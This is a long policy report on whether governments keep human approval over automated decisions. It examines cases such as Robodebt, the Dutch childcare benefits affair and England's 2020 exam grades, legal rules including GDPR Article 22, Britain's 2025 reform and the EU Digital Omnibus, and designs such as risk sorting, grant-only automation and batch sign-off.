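To test this, Niu compared ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. In years after a country's online public services improved, a public database was less likely to record any AI failure there. A 0.1 rise in the services' score, on a scale from zero to one, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. With only 80 observations, the result could fairly easily be due to chance, and a stricter version relied on six countries. Niu accepts that digitally advanced states may simply be safer. The data also don't measure human approval, so the central historical claim, that power moves to whoever drafts, still rests on analogy.

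### Arguments that people will stay in charge

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known opposing case in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did.

They argue that adoption is slow even when inventions come quickly. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing new methods, building products on them, early use, and the later stage in which organisations adapt. He sees a large gap between models and useful products. Electric motors took decades to raise factory output much, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around them. A government agency adopting AI must likewise change its contracts and training, and sometimes the law must change too. If adoption takes that long, people have time to notice problems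 and respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have a financial reason to keep people in control, because a company that lets an unreliable system act unsupervised has to pay for its mistakes. They expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. But their idea of control includes audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shut-offs, as well as approval of each action. An agency could stop requiring human approval altogether and still be under human control in their sense, so their argument supports supervision more than approval.

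Their last main argument is that institutions adapt. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary, new technologies often go through a dangerous early period before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. Meatpacking is a good example for defenders of sign-off. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the packing houses, Congress passed a law in 1906 that put federal inspectors in them. Inspectors still have to examine carcasses before the meat can be sold, even though production lines are much faster now. But the pressure to loosen inspection has continued. In 2019 the Agriculture Department let pork plants' own employees do some of the sorting and removed the limit on line speed. A court struck down the second change in 2021.

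Coal mining is a less encouraging example. Deaths in American mines peaked at over 3,200 in 1907, and Congress did not pass a law requiring both regular inspections and fines until 1969.

These arguments are weaker for benefits and fines than for business. A company loses customers when its product is faulty, whereas Michigan's agency collected money from its mistakes. Slow adoption doesn't guarantee a correction either. The Dutch student grants department took about twenty years to reduce its officers' role to pressing a button, which gave it time to change course, but it then removed the officers.

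*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters a great deal for predictions about humanity as a whole, but an agency can lose its human decision-makers to software that hardly improves, as the Dutch computers help show.

### What the two sides have said to each other

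Most of the direct debate has been between Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI soon outperforming people at almost everything. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, called the disagreement "paradigmatic". The project expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. A September 2025 guide in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why they find it hard to reach a middle ground.

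Two months later both teams published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed, among other things, that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or run critical systems. This agreement is notable because the teams disagree so much about the future, and it supports keeping officials in charge of serious cases. But their dispute is mainly about how fast AI will improve. Past failures are a better guide to whether an agency rebuilds its review staff after something goes wrong.

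### Australia after Robodebt

Robodebt, which raised welfare debts from averaged income, ran for more than four years after its 2015 pilots. The government was about to lose a lawsuit brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato, which prompted it to end the scheme. From November 2019 the department had to find other evidence before it claimed a debt, so officers again had to look into cases.

Legal reform has been slower. In 2023 the royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and the government accepted the recommendation that November. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper a year later, five years after income averaging ended. The department asked what safeguards should apply when agencies automate decisions and did not propose a general return to human approval.

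In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the same welfare system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had given officials discretion over such cancellations in 2022, but the largely automated process did not allow for it. After the royal commission's report, Australia also introduced the care-assessment tool that human assessors cannot override.

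Australia did rebuild some of its human capacity. In late 2023 the government announced 3,000 extra staff for the agency that pays benefits, and the agency's backlog of claims fell sharply the next year. Processing a claim is easier to teach than investigating a disputed debt, but the hiring counts against the idea that a government which has cut its staff can't afford to replace them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

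From about 2013 the Dutch tax authority pursued suspected childcare benefit fraud harshly. A parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove a minor payment, could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Software selected applications for checking and treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then examined the file without knowing why the software had chosen it.

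People therefore took part in these decisions throughout. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, and an official legal adviser warned internally that the authority was in the wrong. Little changed until journalists and two members of parliament pursued the story persistently. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March and stayed in office.

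Officials gained the power to ease repayments in cases of hardship. The government also set up an organisation to examine parents' cases individually, and nearly 70,000 parents applied to it. Its work has taken years and cost billions of euros, far more than careful review of the original files would have. This is the best real example of the last step in the spiral argument, although much of the money is compensation rather than reviewers' pay.

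The lesson did not spread quickly. The Dutch student finance agency, whose predecessor replaced its officers with computers, used an algorithm to choose students for fraud checks until 2023. It was much more likely to investigate students with a migration background, and the minister apologised in 2024.

### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed English schools and the government cancelled exams. Teachers predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject, and schools sent both to the exam boards. The regulator, Ofqual, thought the predictions too generous and designed an algorithm for the boards to apply. For larger classes, the algorithm made little use of the predictions and assigned grades by rank, based on the school's results in earlier years. A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could miss a top grade because nobody there had recently earned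 one.

Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. About 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. Pupils protested in the streets, members of the governing party objected, and on 17 August the government let pupils take the grades their teachers had predicted if those were higher.

Teachers decided grades again in 2021. The share of A-level results graded A or A* rose from about 25 percent in 2019 to about 38 percent in 2020 and 45 percent in 2021, so Ofqual had been right that teachers would be generous. Exams returned in 2022, ending teachers' power to set the grades, and the algorithm was not used again.

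| Case | How long the harm ran | What forced the change | What happened to human decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | More than four years | A court case the government expected to lose | Officers had to investigate debts again; other welfare decisions stayed automated |
| Dutch childcare benefits | At least six years | Journalists, members of parliament and the courts | Officials, who had never left, gained more discretion |
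| English exam grades | Four days | Protests and the deadline for university places | Teachers set grades for two years, then exams returned |

### What made reversal easier

England restored human judgment within days partly because teachers' grades were already on file, so the government needed no new staff or assessments. In Australia and the Netherlands, officials had to reconstruct what people had earned or paid years earlier. How easily an agency can return to human decisions seems to depend a lot on whether people kept deciding cases alongside the software.

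It also mattered who noticed the errors. English pupils learned their grades on the same morning, could compare them with what their teachers expected, and had parents who voted. Dutch parents who received repayment demands saw only their own cases and often assumed they had made a mistake. The agency's own checks did not prompt the reversal in any of the three cases.

Together these cases are evidence against the strongest form of the spiral, in which human judgment cannot return. They better fit the sticky version, in which it is hard to restore. People regained control of the decision that had caused the scandal, but similar systems kept running elsewhere, and agencies corrected those systems only after another failure.

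Lists of reversals probably make reversal look more common than it is, because they can include only failures that somebody discovered. Niu's worry about quiet mistakes matters most here. If a benefits office's software wrongly refuses one claimant in fifty and the refused claimants blame themselves, there is no scandal and nothing prompts the office to bring its reviewers back.

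## Legal requirements for a human decision and how well they hold

A law that requires a human decision applies whether or not anyone complains, so it could protect people who are wrongly refused even when their cases cause no scandal. Britain and the European Union are a good test of how long such a law lasts under pressure for faster decisions. Both had the same rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), until Britain replaced its version on 5 February 2026. The EU has been debating since November 2025 whether to loosen its own.

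### What Article 22 requires

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018 and covers public bodies as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing someone a loan usually counts as similarly significant.

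There are three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

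Only the Article 22 exception for legal authorisation matters much to a government office. A claimant has no contract with the benefits agency, and her consent means little if she gets no money without it. The agency can therefore decide her claim without a human only if a law authorises it. The need for a law gives legislators an occasion for the open debate that Bovens and Zouridis found missing in the Dutch cases.

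Legislators can also authorise automated decisions broadly, without debating each use. One article of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR allows automated decisions wherever they are necessary for a legal duty or a task in the public interest, unless they rely on profiling, in which software evaluates a person's characteristics or behaviour. Agencies can therefore automate whole categories of decisions without another vote.

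The word "solely" is the other weak point, because an agency could try to avoid Article 22 by adding an official who signs everything. European regulators tried to close this gap in guidelines they endorsed in 2018, under which an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

### What Britain put in its place

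Section 80 of Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, making the shift from prohibition to a right of challenge that the ICO described. The lawyer Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules don't apply to decisions made before February.

An organisation may now let software make significant decisions alone for most lawful purposes. It must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A city that used to need a law authorising automated permits can let software refuse the café owner's application and keep one official to handle objections, unless another law reserves the decision for a person. However, software may not decide alone if the organisation relies even partly on the act's new legal ground of "recognised legitimate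 interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

Much of the old prohibition still applies to decisions that rely even partly on sensitive data. Software may make these alone only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This stricter rule covers disability benefits, because they depend on health records. But much of the welfare system already has legal authorisation, because since 1998 social security law has allowed a computer to make decisions that the law assigns to the minister. The reform therefore changes less in welfare offices than in town halls and licensing offices.

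### A minister's power to define human involvement

Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. If a person was meaningfully involved, neither the restrictions on sensitive data nor the safeguards apply.

Article 22D lets the responsible minister specify, by regulation, when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Suppose a minister under pressure to clear a backlog declares that an official is meaningfully involved whenever she has seen the software's recommendation and a one-page summary before approving it. Thousands of decisions that now count as automated would then count as human, even though officials made them the same way as before. The people affected would lose the right to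 ask for human intervention, because the law would treat them as having already had it.

The minister could also use the power against rubber-stamping, for instance by declaring that approval doesn't count if an official handles more than a set number of cases an hour. Parliament put tighter limits on changes to the safeguards. Ministers can add requirements or rule that a particular measure falls short, but they can't remove any of the four. So a government that wanted to weaken the system would find it easier to change the definition.

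Both Houses of Parliament must approve such regulations, though they can't amend them. This is a modest check, because the House of Commons has not voted down a regulation since the 1970s.

The act sets different standards for the police and the intelligence services. Police forces may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect who is unaware of an automated decision should therefore get a human review without asking, whereas a benefit claimant gets one only on request. For the intelligence services, the rules on full automation do not apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This condition is met even if an officer approves every decision without reading it.

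### Why Britain changed the law

The government's guidance, also titled *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, lists the Act's aims as simpler rules for organisations, innovation, help for law enforcement and responsible data-sharing. When ministers introduced the bill in October 2024, they predicted that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years and save time for police officers and health workers. Most of the predicted police savings were unrelated to automated decisions. None of these arguments about growth and efficiency depends on what another government does.

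Rivalry with the EU was more visible when the idea began. In 2021 a taskforce the prime minister had asked to find regulatory opportunities in Brexit recommended removing Article 22, arguing that it made automating routine processes costly and impractical. Most respondents to a public consultation opposed removal, and the Conservative government decided to rewrite the article instead. Its bill lapsed when the 2024 election was called, and Labour introduced a similar change a few months later. Governments of both main parties wanted looser rules mainly because they hoped to encourage innovation, and did not argue that foreign agencies were deciding cases faster.

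The act also requires the ICO to weigh innovation and competition alongside privacy, as the legal scholar Barczentewicz notes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Competition here means competition between companies, not between governments trying to approve things faster.

The case for reform was largely about companies, such as lenders and employers that want to automate routine decisions. But Article 22 also covered public bodies, so a reform meant to help business also removed a check on government. Competitiveness can therefore weaken human approval even when no public agency has a rival, and less visibly than in a race between two governments.

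### What the European Commission proposed

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* traces the package to a programme intended to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and "radically lighten the regulatory load". The Commission expects the package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

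The Commission's version of Article 22 would allow a significant decision to be "based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are already exceptions to the general ban. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, concludes that the Commission wants to abandon the ban. That seems too strong, because fully automated significant decisions outside those situations would still be unlawful.

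In practice, the Commission's proposal would change the exception for contracts. At present a bank may struggle to show that an automated loan decision is necessary if an employee could have made it just as well. The proposal would make the exception available even if a person could have made the decision. Public agencies use a different exception, for decisions authorised by law. Its wording would stay essentially the same, so a benefits agency would gain almost nothing. On this point the Commission was much more cautious than Britain.

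The EU's data protection authorities objected only mildly to the change. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion, *Digital Omnibus*, in February 2026. In it, they "strongly urge" legislators to reject a narrower definition of personal data, but they list the change to automated decisions among those that need fine-tuning and ask for clarification to make it "meaningful and legally sound".

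### Whether the Council dropped the change

The proposal can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agree on a text. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in early 2026, circulated a first compromise in February. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) strikes out deleted words. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been removed. The German news site Netzpolitik reported the same in *Datenschutz-Reform*.

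By May this was only partly true. Barczentewicz, who favours looser rules, found that the presidency's text of 21 May kept much of the Commission's rewrite of Article 22 but restored the words "right not to be subject". The text moved the point about contracts to Recital 38, an explanatory passage that can influence how courts read the law but doesn't bind like an article. It also gave the European Data Protection Board the job of specifying criteria for decisions based on profiling. BSA (2026), the software companies' trade association, complained that the compromise texts "roll back GDPR simplification".

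Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that a draft mandate went to the member states' ambassadors in June. The governments agreed on a position only on 21 October, the date of Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists Article 22 among the changes, which would fit either a version as mild as the one in May or no change at all.

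Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft in June. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament had still not adopted a position by 24 November, when Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin once Parliament adopted one. The original Article 22 remains law until the two sides agree.

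A provision deleted at this stage may return. In May the Council's text left out a provision that would make it easier to use personal data for AI, but EU governments approved a version of it in October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), citing the privacy group noyb. Noyb also reports that most members of Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, tend to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members want to keep the current rules, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

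The EU has kept its older rule on human decisions for now, but it adopted the other half of the package in June 2026. That half postponed to December 2027 the human oversight duties in the AI Act, a separate law from 2024. The duties cover high-risk systems, including many that public bodies use to decide on benefits. Once they apply, people will have to be able to oversee and override these systems, but in most cases they won't have to approve each decision.

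### Whether one jurisdiction pulled the other

Fear of losing business to Britain does not seem to have driven the EU's proposal, although Britain passed its act in June 2025 and the Commission made its proposal five months later. Such a fear would have given the Commission good reason to copy Britain's change for all organisations, but it mainly proposed easing the exception for contracts. The first compromise text, which appeared in the same month that Britain's new articles took effect, moved away from Britain's approach.

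Lobbyists on both sides appeal to competition. Barczentewicz calls the contrast between Britain and the EU "stark", but he is comparing their cookie rules. Check My Ads (2026) and other campaign groups warned member states in a letter that "a deregulatory race to the bottom will not make Europe more competitive." The letter shows that campaigners fear such a race, but it isn't evidence that governments are competing to deregulate. Much of the European debate about competitiveness is about American and Chinese technology companies, and Britain is a minor concern.

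The EU's influence on Britain is better documented. Personal data can flow freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies that rely on those transfers would suffer if Britain lost this status, so British governments have had a strong reason not to loosen their rules too far. This pressure resembles Vogel's California effect, with the EU as the strict market. In December 2025, after Britain had passed the new act, the Commission renewed its finding until the end of 2031. The renewal suggests that the Commission regards Britain's new articles as tolerable, which makes it easier for other countries to adopt similar ones. The EU's Court of Justice could still disagree, as it has twice done with the Commission's arrangements for sending data to the United States.

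### Who could remove the harder barriers

Ordinary legislation can undo Article 22 and its British replacement. Of the other barriers listed below, some are harder to remove and one is much easier.

| Barrier | What it prevents | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| French Constitutional Council ruling, 2018 | An individual administrative decision based only on an algorithm that revises its own rules | The Constitutional Council, by changing its view, or a constitutional amendment |
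| Germany's section 35a, in force since 2017 | A fully automated administrative act without legal permission, or one that involves discretion | The federal parliament, by ordinary law |
| EU court's SCHUFA judgment, 2023 | Use of a decisive score to avoid Article 22 | The EU's legislators, by rewriting Article 22, or the court itself |
| Australia's Pintarich judgment, 2018 | Treating an automated letter as a decision if no official made up her mind | Parliament, one statute at a time, or the High Court |
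| US federal guidance on high-impact AI, 2025 | Consequential uses of AI without testing, human oversight and appeals | The White House budget office; each agency can also grant waivers |

In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which can strike down legislation, upheld the law on conditions. An agency must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case, so it can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. If the person appeals to the agency, it can't base its answer solely on an algorithm.

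The French constitutional limit on systems that revise their own rules is hard to remove, because an amendment needs the support of both chambers of parliament, followed by a referendum or a three-fifths vote of the two chambers sitting together. But the limit may not rule out language models. A language model learns during training, and its supplier can fix it before an agency starts to use it, so it need not revise its own rules while it decides cases. The duty to explain decisions is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can yet give a detailed and reliable account of how such a model reached a particular answer.

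In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for judgment. Putting tables on a pavement normally requires a special-use permit, which is discretionary, so a city bound by this rule could not let software issue one on its own. It could let software set a fee that follows from a fixed table of rates.

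This rule separates routine cases from the rest more clearly than the American officials' term "benign" does. It also bars automating decisions that require interpreting a vague standard, which *The Agentic State* predicts AI agents will take over. If that work becomes cheap to automate, ministries will have a reason to ask for exceptions. The parliament could grant them one field at a time, since a later law on a particular subject takes precedence over the general rule.

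**The EU court's SCHUFA judgment.** SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan asked for details of her score, and SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies could avoid Article 22, SCHUFA by saying that it made no decision and the lender by saying that a person made it. The court also confirmed that Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions in principle, so it protects people even if they don't object.

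Under the judgment, if an agency buys risk scores and its officials nearly always follow them, the scoring may count as the decision, even though an official signs each letter. British courts may take the judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

In 2014 an Australian tax official entered details into a computer system, which produced a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter seemed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, in settlement of his debt. Pintarich borrowed money and paid. The tax office then said it had never decided to cancel the rest of the interest, and that the official had not read the letter before it went out. In 2018 the Federal Court agreed, by two judges to one, that no such decision had been made. The majority held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward sign of that conclusion.

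The Pintarich judgment protected the agency from its own letter at the expense of someone who had relied on it, though it could also be read as protecting human decisions. The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, warned that complex decisions made without human thought were becoming unremarkable and that the law needed to adapt. Many Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. Social security law has such a provision, so the judgment would not have helped much against Robodebt.

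In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, sets the main rules for AI in federal agencies. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. This definition isn't limited to decisions made solely by AI, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official sign each decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a human review and an appeal.

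An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system by finding, in writing, that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to the budget office. The second ground is worrying because an agency that has cut its reviewers could describe human oversight as such an impediment, and the officer who decides works for that agency. The memorandum itself is also easy to replace, as its Biden administration predecessor was after only about a year.

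The US Constitution provides a firmer barrier, which only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could remove. Government can't take away a benefit without due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is required by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of an additional safeguard, and its cost to the government. This test is close to the break-even rule for human review, and it similarly weakens the case for adding a human reviewer as software becomes more accurate.

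### Whether the law only delays the loss

A sceptic might say that requiring a human decision matters little, because a law that makes an official sign can't make her read the file. On this view, overloaded agencies will rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, and the law will only delay open automation.

A strict law may even encourage officials to sign off on software's decisions without careful review. If an agency can't lawfully automate and can't afford such review, a quick signature is the easiest way to look compliant. The person affected then isn't told that software decided her case and that no official examined it.

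Britain's reform reduces this incentive by making it lawful to automate openly. In the hypothetical licensing office, officials who spend 72 seconds on each of 3,000 cases a day use 60 hours of staff time. If software decided every case and an official spent half an hour on each objection, the same 60 hours would cover 120 objections, or 4 percent of cases. Below that rate, open automation takes less staff time than pretending to review. It is also more honest, and refused applicants learn how to reach a person. This is a fairly good argument for the reform, but the agency saves more time when fewer people object, so it has a reason to make the right to human intervention slow to use or hard to find.

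Courts don't have to accept a signature as proof that a person made the decision. In one Dutch case, four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the closures as automated decisions. The SCHUFA judgment rests on similar reasoning.

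To win such a case, though, a person needs evidence of how long the official spent on her file or how often officials disagree with the software, and the agency has that evidence. In a separate Dutch case, Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to learn how the company's systems treated them. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute reexamined four similar workplace cases as if the Digital Omnibus had already been law, and concluded that workers would find such claims harder to prove. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, a Netzpolitik article, gives one reason. An employer could resist a request for data by arguing that the worker wanted it for a dispute and not to protect her privacy. The Council's February text would allow such refusals only when the organisation can demonstrate that the request has an abusive intention. The rules on access may matter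 more than the wording of Article 22 to people trying to show that officials approve the software's decisions without real review.

Legal requirements also delay the removal of human approval, which is more useful than the sceptic allows. In 2020 the US Small Business Administration dropped its internal two-person rule within weeks. Britain took almost five years to replace Article 22 after the taskforce proposed removing it, and in that time opponents blocked outright removal and secured safeguards. The EU still has not changed its version a year after the Commission's proposal. Such delays give people time to find out how well automated systems work.

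Legislatures do not always protect human approval. The Dutch parliament passed the laws that removed officials from decisions on student grants and traffic fines, and the US Congress removed a check on emergency loans in 2020. Once a law authorises automation, a court can usually review only whether the agency has followed that law.

The law is therefore better at preventing the open removal of human approval than at preserving real examination. It can help preserve examination if the legal test is what the official actually did and the affected person can get the records to show it. Britain's Article 22D is the most worrying of these provisions because a minister could use it to declare a quick glance "meaningful", settling in advance the question that the Amsterdam court was free to examine.

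## Ways to keep human approval without slowing every case

A law can require an official to decide a case without ensuring she has time to read the file, and few budget offices would pay for enough reviewers to keep up with a tenfold rise in cases. Several designs need far less human time, but each has drawbacks, and an agency in a hurry can apply most of them too loosely.

### Sorting cases by risk

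Most proposals start with rules for which cases a person must see. In GovLoop's *Why Human-in-the-Loop Is the Architecture for Government AI*, the technology adviser Chris Radich recommends that software pass a case to a person when policy requires it, when the software's confidence is too low, or when the decision calls for judgment. In most government settings, he would not let AI deny a benefit or approve a payment without human oversight.

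Risk can mean the harm a mistake would do or the likelihood that the software will make one. An outsider can judge the harm, since losing a disability benefit is plainly worse than waiting for a café table permit. Estimates of the likelihood usually come from the software's own confidence score. That score could be very high for a café's drawing that leaves out a bus stop, because nothing in the file suggests one is missing.

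*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the law professor Nicholas Caputo, sorts decisions by how much discretion they involve. Caputo thinks AI suits high-volume decisions that apply fairly fixed criteria, including disability claims. When officials must trade one public value against another, he thinks AI should only clarify the choices. Sorting decisions by potential harm instead would send many disability claims to a person, because a claimant's rent may depend on the answer. Caputo proposes closer scrutiny of the system that decides such claims, which is a different protection from having an official examine each one.

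With 30,000 cases a day, the office's 100 reviewers can still spend twelve minutes on each of the riskiest tenth. If 15 percent of cases need that much review, the reviewers can't get to 1,500 of them a day, and the easiest solution is to call those low-risk. What counts as high risk then depends on how many reviewers the office has. An agency could prevent this by publishing a list of decisions that always go to a person, and by letting only someone who isn't responsible for the backlog change the list.

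### Machines that may grant but not refuse

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using advanced analytics in 2013 to manage a backlog of visa applications, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice*. IRCC's current rules, set out in *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, allow its tools to approve all or part of a routine application, but not to refuse one or recommend that an officer refuse it.

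When someone applies to Canada's immigration department for a visitor record, which can extend a stay in the country, a tool first sorts the application. An officer reviews complex cases in full. In routine cases, the tool approves the applicant's eligibility, and an officer then does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the tool's finding. For some other types of application, the department has automated the whole approval, including the final decision, using rules that its officers wrote. A person still signs off on every refusal.

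Grant-only automation, which leaves refusals to officials, protects applicants against the decision that hurts them most. It does not protect people harmed by a wrong approval, such as the wheelchair user in the café case. Lax approvals can also cost a lot of money, as the US Small Business Administration's pandemic loans show. Grant-only automation works best where a mistaken approval does little harm or is easy to reverse.

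Officers also know that the tool did not approve the files that reach them. Suppose they would refuse 10 percent of all applications, and the tool approves the easiest 60 percent. All the refusals then fall among the other 40 percent, so an officer who used to refuse one application in ten now refuses one in four without becoming stricter. She may come to expect a reason to refuse. IRCC says that officers still approve most of the applications the tool passes on, and its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* describes training on what it means when a tool does not approve a case.

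Some of the sorting rules come from machine learning on past files. If officers used to be slower to approve people from certain countries, the tool may class fewer of those people's applications as routine, so they will wait longer even though no machine has refused them. The department reviews its rules for such problems but keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud, so applicants can't check them.

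Digital Watch's *Canada's IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* reports that machine learning could flag straightforward, low-risk files for faster review, with an officer still verifying the result. An officer who receives a file marked low-risk has a good reason to read it quickly, so human review could weaken. The ban on automated refusals seems to be policy rather than law, because the immigration act lets officers use automated systems to make decisions and doesn't limit this to approvals. A later government could probably drop the ban without going to Parliament.

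The rule that only an officer can refuse an application does not set how long the officer must spend on it, so refusals can still speed up. Many officers use Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' data more conveniently and, according to the department, recommends nothing. In *Haghshenas v Canada*, a man argued that AI had helped to refuse his work permit. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* recounts that the judge found that a visa officer had made the decision. The judge then considered only whether the decision was reasonable.

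If software granted the licensing office's easy approvals, the same 100 reviewers could handle a little more than twice the original volume. At ten times the original volume, the harder cases would still require about 470 reviewers.

### Signing rules and batches

An official can approve the rule that decides the cases instead of each case, as Canada's immigration department (IRCC) does for its fully automated approvals. Before the department uses a rule, lawyers check it against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, policy staff compare it with government guidance, migration officers ask whether it fits the program, and data analysts check that it groups applications sensibly. One review covers every later case, so this approach is practical at almost any volume. But nobody looks at the individual applicant, and a rule can't anticipate every circumstance.

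The reviewers can read IRCC's rules because they are written as if-then statements. The department says it doesn't decide applications with "black-box" technology, whose logic people can't follow. A language model has no such rules to approve. An official can approve its instructions and test results, but a supplier's update may change its answers while the instructions stay the same.

Caputo proposes requiring an agency to give notice and explain the likely effects whenever an update to its AI system materially changes the outcomes, the factors behind them or the people affected. An agency could test for such changes by running the old and new versions on the same 10,000 past cases. However, comparing each version only with the previous one can miss gradual changes. If notice is required for a rise in refusals of more than 2 percent, three updates that each add 1.5 percent will pass unannounced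 and raise refusals by about 4.6 percent. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the last one that an official approved.

Batch approval can keep the official closer to the cases, though it didn't in the Small Business Administration's pandemic lending. In a better version, the official would read a few randomly chosen files from each batch and send the whole batch back if she found a mistake. Reading five files out of 50 would take her one hour instead of ten. She would have a 42 percent chance of drawing at least one wrong decision if the batch contained five, and a 10 percent chance if it contained only one. Most batches with one or two mistakes would still go out under her name. Decision letters should therefore say that an official approved the batch, so that applicants don't assume she read their files.

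### Letting AI prepare the file

AI can also reduce the time officials spend reading while they still approve every case. It can summarise the documents, link each statement in a draft decision to the page that supports it, and list what is missing. This keeps more of human approval than the other designs do, because every applicant still has a named official who can refuse to approve the decision.

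An official who decides cases from an AI-written summary sees only what the software includes. If the summary omits a doctor's letter, she will decide as though the applicant had never sent it. An agency may add a second AI to check the first one's work, but this helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Suppose the first AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the second catches 80 percent of those errors. One wrong decision in every 100 gets through. If both run on the same model, the second may misread a blurred payslip just as the first did. If it catches only 20 percent of the errors, four wrong decisions in every 100 get through. The office can't easily tell the difference from approval rates, since the second AI approves about 96 percent of drafts in the first case and 99 percent in the second. The official may also check less closely when two AIs have agreed.

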